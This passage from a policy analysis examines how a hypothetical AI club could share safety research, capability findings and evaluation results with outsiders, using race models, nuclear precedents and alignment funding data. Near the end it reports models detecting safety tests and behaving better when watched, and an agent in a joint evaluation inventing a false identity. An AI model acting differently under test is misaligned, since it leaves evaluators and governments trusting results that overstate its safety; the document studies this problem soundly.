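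Publishing a finished result is less risky than the joint work Bucknall and colleagues mainly consider. It gives nobody access to the club's computers, so it creates little opportunity for sabotage. However, a rival may not trust a verification tool it didn't help design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them, which would let both sides check for back doors.

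### When safer methods speed up the race

A developer that learns how to make its models safer may respond by building more dangerous ones. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. If new research makes safety cheaper, a developer faces the safety-performance trade-off. It can keep its performance the same and enjoy the lower risk, or it can use the improvement to increase performance.

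GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* gives the example of a breakthrough that makes many, but not all, AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Everyone receives the research. Developers may then feel able to build systems they would previously have considered too dangerous. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which refers to a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four co-authors, concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

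An invented example shows how far the response can go. Suppose a developer's business is worth 1 + p, where p is the performance it adds and can be at most 2. A disaster would destroy the whole business and has probability p/A, where A measures safety knowledge. The developer chooses p to maximise the expected value, (1 + p)(1 − p/A), which gives p = (A − 1)/2 until p reaches 2.

| Safety knowledge, A | Risk if performance stayed at 0.5 | Performance the developer chooses | Actual risk |
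|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 2 | 25% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2 | 10% |

The first doubling of safety knowledge makes a disaster more likely. The developer is better off, since it gains more from the extra performance than it loses from the extra risk, but anyone who would suffer from the disaster without sharing the profits is worse off. Further improvements reduce the risk because the developer has no useful ways left to take more. The effect of sharing safety research therefore depends on how much more risk developers take in response.

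Gan uses a model of three competing labs to estimate how risk changes when each month of safety research teaches labs more than before. He starts from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe and compares the risk if the labs kept their original speed with the risk once they adjust it.

| Speed of safety learning | Risk at the original speed | Computing labs then spend on capability research | Risk after they adjust | Share of the gain lost |
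|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 25% faster | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% faster | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as fast | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so most of it remains. Keeping labs ignorant would not make them careful. When they learn a quarter more slowly than in the baseline, they devote as much computing as they can to capability research, and the risk rises to 89%.

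These results apply to a lasting increase in the speed of learning. Under the same formulas, a single gift of knowledge can have a worse effect. If a gift reduced the danger at every stage by about 8%, labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe would rise slightly, to about 77%. A gift that halved the danger would still lower the chance of catastrophe, to 57%, because labs can spend at most 95% of their computing on capability research. If labs did not speed up at all, it would fall to 50%.

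The two cases differ because faster learning gives labs more knowledge for each month they wait, while a single release of findings reduces the danger they could remove by waiting. This favours a steady flow of findings over an occasional release, at least for small improvements. Gan's numbers are illustrative and his model leaves out foreign rivals, so it cannot show how China would respond to a release from an American-led club. His results do suggest that the club should combine sharing with limits on how fast developers can go, if it can get developers to agree.

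### Publishing capability research

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its findings about how to make AI more capable. The labs would then slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

This happens for two reasons. First, rivals would learn everything a lab discovered at the same moment it did, so working faster would not improve its chance of winning the commercial prize. Second, each lab's research would also make every other lab's models more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so a lab would have to weigh all the danger its work created instead of only a third of it. Removing the prize alone, while labs kept their findings private, would leave the risk at 12%.

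Actual publication would fall short of this. A lab that delays publishing keeps a head start until it does, and with Gan's figures, a six-month lead makes a lab about 1.6 times as likely as a rival to win the prize. Each lab would also be tempted to keep its most valuable work private while reading what the others had published. Foreign developers would get the findings too, and might use them without publishing anything in return.

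An AI club could come closer to Gan's ideal among its own members by requiring them to share every result immediately. That would remove their reason to race one another but not their reason to race outsiders. Publishing results to the whole world would also help people who want to misuse AI, a danger Gan's calculation leaves out. His result is therefore a good argument for openness within a club but a much weaker one for publishing capability research.

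### Trading knowledge for restraint

A club could also share knowledge with non-members in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement because the race resumes if either side breaks it.

An example with invented numbers shows when both sides would accept. Suppose winning the race is worth 20 more to each state than losing it. The laggard gets 5 from the everyday uses of new AI, whether it does the research itself or receives the leader's older discoveries. If the laggard does its own research, it spends 3, and each side loses 1 from the resulting accidents. If the leader shares, it loses 3 in business.

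| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard gets from racing | Laggard gets from the deal | Leader loses from a race | Leader loses from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | Laggard refuses |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Deal |
| 5% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Leader refuses |

A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win than take the deal. One that is far behind would accept the deal, but poses too small a threat for the leader to offer it. Stafford and Trager similarly find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

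With other numbers, the leader might refuse a deal or not need one. If winning were worth only 5 more than losing, the leader in the example would refuse at all three distances, because it would lose less from a race than from sharing. If everyday AI were worth 2 to the laggard instead of 5, the most distant laggard would drop out without any deal.

Cash is less simple than it seems, because the laggard could take a single large payment and carry on racing. With yearly payments, the leader moves further ahead while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard expects the payments to stop in the fifth year, it will resume racing in the fourth, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this and will not pay in the fourth year, so the laggard resumes racing in the third, and the deal can unravel back to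 the start.

A leader can maintain a steady lead over a laggard by sharing an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard could then still rejoin the race if the leader stopped, and that threat gives the leader a reason to continue.

Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. A laggard might run a small secret project, but a project large enough to win would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide. If the leader catches the laggard running a secret project, the laggard also risks losing a steady supply of useful technology.

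Safety research is a poor thing to trade in this way. If the laggard broke the agreement, the leader would have to punish it by withholding knowledge that prevents accidents. Those accidents would harm the leader too, so the threat would be hard to believe. The leader would do better to give its safety research away and trade something it could withhold without endangering itself, such as older models or tools for medicine and industry.

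The condition on the gap is also hard to meet in AI today. Chinese developers are only a few months behind the American leaders by some measures, which may be too close for China to give up the race. Most middle powers are so far behind that the United States has little reason to offer them a deal to stay out. A well-funded club of middle powers might get close enough to be offered one, but it would first have to spend a lot of money on a race it hoped to avoid.

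### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager named their idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but only nine have it today.

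The treaty fits the model fairly well. Countries such as Sweden and West Germany could probably have built a bomb, so the nuclear powers had reason to offer them something. But these countries had not built one yet, and help with nuclear energy was valuable to them.

It is harder to tell how much the technology mattered, because many of these countries also relied on American protection, which gave them less need for a bomb of their own. The political scientist Dane Swango has questioned whether the United States saw civilian help as something given in return for joining the treaty, since it also helped some countries that did not join.

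Other critics think the sharing did harm. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the non-proliferation regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good, although most scholars and policymakers want some kind of regime. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the treaty. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, although treaty members were less likely to do so. But countries that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for help, which would make the help look more harmful than it was.

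This danger would be greater in AI. A power station needs further equipment and material before it can contribute to a bomb, but a model that helps chemists design medicines may need only different instructions to help them design poisons. A club that traded AI knowledge for restraint should therefore require inspections before it shares anything, as nuclear suppliers began to do after India's test.

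### Who pays for research that everyone can use

Research that a club gives away cannot earn back its cost, so somebody has to fund it for other reasons. One possible funder is the Alignment Project, which is led by the UK AI Security Institute. The project supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

The fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million for its first 60 projects, which are in eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

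| Type of funder | Members |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | The AI institutes of Britain, Canada and Australia, and the British research funders UKRI and ARIA |
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services |
| Research organisations, charities and private funds | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures |

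Most governments pay nothing towards the fund, although any of them could benefit from its results. Those that contribute also gain something for themselves, as allies do from their own armies. At the launch, the UK government said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that outside researchers can explore ideas that do not fit a company's plans. It adds that OpenAI's $7.5 million does not influence which projects the fund selects.

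*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, makes applicants' plans for sharing their results part of their score. This encourages researchers to share their findings, but it is weaker than a duty to publish. The rules also leave room for funders' own interests, since each funder may judge applications by its own criteria and companies that apply must accept additional terms set by the funding partners. An AI club that wants its safety research to reach outsiders should require publication in its grant agreements, with a short list of exceptions.

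Funding is the larger problem. OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million makes up a fifth of the fund, so losing that one company could seriously damage it. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Short grants add to the uncertainty. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects it funds directly should last four to six months, and those in the wider programme six to 24 months. A university would struggle to recruit a new researcher for a four-month project.

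Still, the fund is large for its field. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, spent roughly $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before the fund launched, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. ARIA's programme on safeguarded AI was much bigger, at £59 million.

Charitable money may grow, but it partly depends on the industry it is meant to make safer. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that the non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, about as much as the whole Alignment Project has, and that the next wave of charitable funding depends on two stock market listings. If AI companies' share prices fell, safety researchers could lose their funding while the models they study remained in use.

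An AI club could raise far more than the Alignment Project by spending a set share of its membership fees on safety research. If the club's budget were $16 billion a year, the earlier rough estimate for a leading developer, a 5% share would be $800 million, or about 22 times the Alignment Project's total.

### What to publish, share or withhold

The club could sort its safety research by what an outsider could do with it.

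| | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Incident-reporting standards, reviews of evidence, ways to label AI-generated content, general methods for checking computing use | Free to everyone, as soon as the work is ready |
| Share under conditions | Training methods that make models both safer and more capable, detailed designs for inspection devices, time on a shared cluster | For developers that accept inspections or limits on training |
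| Withhold | Techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, weaknesses in power grids or other infrastructure, details of how the club protects its weights | Only for members' staff who need them |

Publication should be the default, and anyone who wants to keep a result secret should have to say what harm publishing it would do. Otherwise a developer could call almost any useful finding sensitive. The people who decide whether to withhold a result should not work for the part of the club that sells its model.

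The conditions should loosen when an accident looks likely. In the earlier example, the method was worth $2 billion a year to members. If publishing it would cost them $3 billion because competitors could use it to improve their models, the club should not publish it. But if giving it to only the one dangerous developer would cost members $500 million in lost advantage, the club should do so, even if that developer refused inspections.

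The club should also set an end date for secrecy. Once competitors have worked out a training method themselves, keeping it secret protects nothing and leaves the slowest developers without it. The club would find most of these cases by reviewing its secrets every six months. It could keep the details of how it secures its model weights secret for as long as those security measures are in use.

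## Sharing evaluations with non-members

A government that buys access to an AI club's model will want to know how safe the model is, and the club will want to know the same about models built elsewhere. Each could learn much from the other's evaluations. But a rival can also use test results to judge how close it is to the leader, and a developer can train its next model on published test questions.

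### Four things a club can share

A club could share its test methods, the questions, the results, or the techniques its testers use to draw out a model's full ability, and the risks of sharing each differ a great deal.

| | Who gains | What could leak | Does sharing spoil it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | New testers, and members who want comparable results | Very little | Rarely |
| Questions | Outsiders who want to repeat the test | Dangerous details, in tests on weapons or hacking | Yes, if they enter training data |
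| Results | Governments and companies deciding whether to use a model | How far a developer has got, and where its model is weak | No, but they go out of date when the model changes |
| Techniques for drawing out abilities | Outsiders testing their own models | Ways around safeguards, and ways to get more from any model | Sometimes, because developers may block them |

Evaluation methods are the easiest information to share. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American AI institutes share testing standards and software with other governments' institutes by default, decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and results for released models, and withhold results for unreleased models. She also notes that common standards spare companies conflicting demands in different countries.

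Test questions lose their value when models train on them. Suppose a new model would score 60% on a 1,000-question test it had never seen. If the club publishes 800 of the questions and the developer trains the model on them, it might score 95% on those and 60% on the 200 the club kept back. Its overall score would be 88%, and only the hidden questions would show that this overstates its ability. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute warns that hiding a few questions may not be enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. It recommends withholding a large proportion.

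The techniques in the last row of the table are called capability elicitation. Testers reword instructions, give the model more time to reason or switch off its safeguards, because a model may be able to do things it does not do under its default settings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, gives general advice on this, such as refining instructions on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting scores only on the rest. Such advice helps an outsider find dangers in its own model and reveals almost nothing sensitive. But if a specific prompt gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the Canadian institute would send that prompt only to the developer and to trusted bodies such as government institutes.

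### What a result reveals about the race

Rivals learn little from published scores for a released model, because they can test it themselves, but they can learn much more from scores for an unreleased one. Suppose a club's released model scores 70 on a hard programming test and its unreleased model scores 85, while a rival's best model scores 68. The rival thinks it has almost caught up, and would learn from publication that it is 17 points behind. If the rival instead had a secret model that scored 84, it would learn that the two were nearly level. The club would not know beforehand which of these the rival would learn. Thurnherr adds that leaked results could point competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

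Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model what states do with such knowledge. As in Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. But the better performer no longer wins for certain. With two states, the chance that the first wins is

1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

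where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 2, a state half a unit ahead in performance wins 73% of the time, and when m is 10 it wins more than 99% of the time.

The table shows the risk of disaster when both states know the gap in capability between them. These risks follow from the model's formulas if each state considers losing as bad as a disaster.

| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
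|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 3% | 0.2% |

When a lead is fairly decisive, states cut safety sharply if they learn that they are level, because a small shortcut could win the race. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard is unlikely to win even if it drops every precaution. When luck matters more, as in the first column, level states have little to gain from shortcuts and take none, so the danger comes mainly from laggards.

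Publishing results could therefore raise or lower the risk. Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare this public information with private information, where each state knows only its own capability. In their main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When m is 6, a half-unit lead in performance wins 95% of the time.

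The order changes because, as leads become less decisive, closely matched states that can see each other quickly grow careful. States that cannot see their rivals adjust more slowly, and the weak ones among them keep taking risks in case the other side is weak too.

Publishing may add little danger. If the better performer always wins, the risk in the same example is about 49% with either kind of information. But in the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where capabilities varied more and enmity was lower, public information made the risk almost four times as high.

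In Armstrong and colleagues' model, outcomes were safest when states knew nobody's capability, not even their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such ignorance is at least as safe as private information. But governments and developers test their own AI systems, so they will not be that ignorant. In practice, a club has to choose between keeping capability information private and making it public, and keeping it private is not always safer.

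Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. In contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 sped up the space race by showing the United States that its rival was slightly ahead. The first American satellite followed four months later. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and they are better evidence about speed than about accidents.

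It is hard to say how decisive a lead in frontier AI would be. Developers can predict fairly well what they will gain from more computing power, which suggests a high m, but they still depend on research ideas that may not work. A club that is unsure could publish full results for its released models and, for unreleased ones, say only whether they passed a fixed safety threshold. This would tell outsiders something about the danger without giving rivals a score to compare with their own.

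Rivals can also misread scores. ISED's guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scored 87% might not be ahead. A club that publishes a score without this range could make a race look closer, or less close, than it is.

### The network of government institutes

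The main group of governments that test AI models together is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025 when the UK became the coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

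Admission seems to have involved some discretion. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but the United States announced that Kenya would be the last to join at that stage.

The network has published three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public sets of questions to see how their choice of settings affected the results. The second, published in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

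The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. One part of the exercise tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others could lead the agent to leak private information.

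The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless task, as did some that could not work the tools. The Canadian team found that both models sometimes did less harm in Farsi than in English only because they were worse at using tools in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

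Two other models also graded the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. A government that receives a result from an automated grader should therefore ask how many answers people checked.

Non-members can read most of what the network learned about testing. The reports describe the methods and many of the problems, and the testing programs Inspect and Moonshot are public. But Seah and colleagues identify the models they tested only as A, B and so on. A bank in Brazil could use the report to design its own test, but not to learn which product to avoid. The network's *Mission Statement* mentions sharing results from members' domestic evaluations, which could be much more useful to an outsider choosing a model.

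Even some members may depend on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and marked answers in Kiswahili, one of the three languages, along with Telugu and Hindi, in which the automated graders were least reliable. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, but a state that only receives reports is in a weaker position than both.

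### What China shares

China is not a member of the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that China was left out at the start and launched its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), partly to gain a say in international discussions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It brings together leading experts, but faces obstacles to gaining the influence it seeks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

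Chinese developers publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately.

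Members can download Chinese open-weight models and test them, but Chinese institutes cannot do the same with the leading American models. China therefore has more to gain from exchanging results on released models, while the United States has more to gain from learning what Chinese companies test before release.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and China agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. An incident alert reveals less about a developer's position than a full set of test scores, so alerts are a sensible place to begin. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that China is also building its own safety benchmark. If the benchmark covers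 different dangers from Western ones or scores them differently, Chinese and Western results will be hard to compare even if both sides publish them.

### Models that recognise a test

A shared evaluation result is less informative if the model detected the test. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of ordinary use but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2% of them. If its successor detects 95%, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5% and may conclude that the new model is safer, although it behaves no better in ordinary use.

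Models' awareness of being tested already affects real evaluations. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. One agent invented a false identity and applied for a social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

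Testers can search a model's written reasoning for comments about being tested, and NAAIMES advises them to report any they find. But its guide warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Sharing evaluations can make this problem worse, because a model trained on published test scenarios may recognise similar ones more easily.

An outsider should trust bad results more than good ones. If a model helps with fraud during a test, it can clearly do so, but a refusal may only show that it detected the test. A club that shares a good result should also share what it has seen of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

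### Options for outsiders

Public summaries are the easiest way to inform non-members. ISED's guidance recommends that they include the purpose and method of the test, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the scores and any conflict of interest. Non-members would still have to trust the club, which might want to sell them the model. For tests of biological weapons risk, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a level between publication and secrecy, in which some details are shared only with trusted experts. A club could share those details with experts from non-member states without giving them access to its models.

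A club could also run tests at an outsider's request. A government might want to know whether the club's model would help someone attack its power grid, but its questions could reveal the grid's weaknesses. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing must protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions, and that current methods protect the questions especially poorly. Companies struggle to arrange such tests too. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models.

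Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's results instead of repeating the test. This would save time and money, but a developer could take its model to the most lenient tester. Results from one country may also not hold in another. In the joint test of agents, the larger model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. Recognition makes most sense for specific tests that both sides run in the same way, with each country adding its own tests in local languages.

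A neutral tester would suit states that do not trust each other, such as the United States and China. It could keep its questions secret and tell each side only whether the other's model had passed. But if it held copies of both countries' models, it would be a prime target for spies. If it tested them on the developers' own computers, the developers could see the questions. The United States and China would have to solve this problem before either relied on a neutral tester for its most advanced models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on checking AI commitments.

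Britain has proposed a broader agreement that could include several of these options. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

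Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, which is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. That expertise would help governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. But the announcement does not cover who would choose the independent experts, which models they could see or who would receive their findings. If the experts published scores for unreleased models, the compact could intensify a close race. Reports of incidents and failed safeguards would be less likely to do so.

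The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, which are outside the institutes' network, but it does not include Singapore, which has led much of the joint testing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. China may not see the British institute as neutral, because the institute works closely with American companies and coordinates a network that excludes China. Britain could make the compact easier for China to accept by inviting CnAISDA to help write the standards and to join a test of models that anyone can already download. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model, and Chinese and Western testers could check whether they get the same results.
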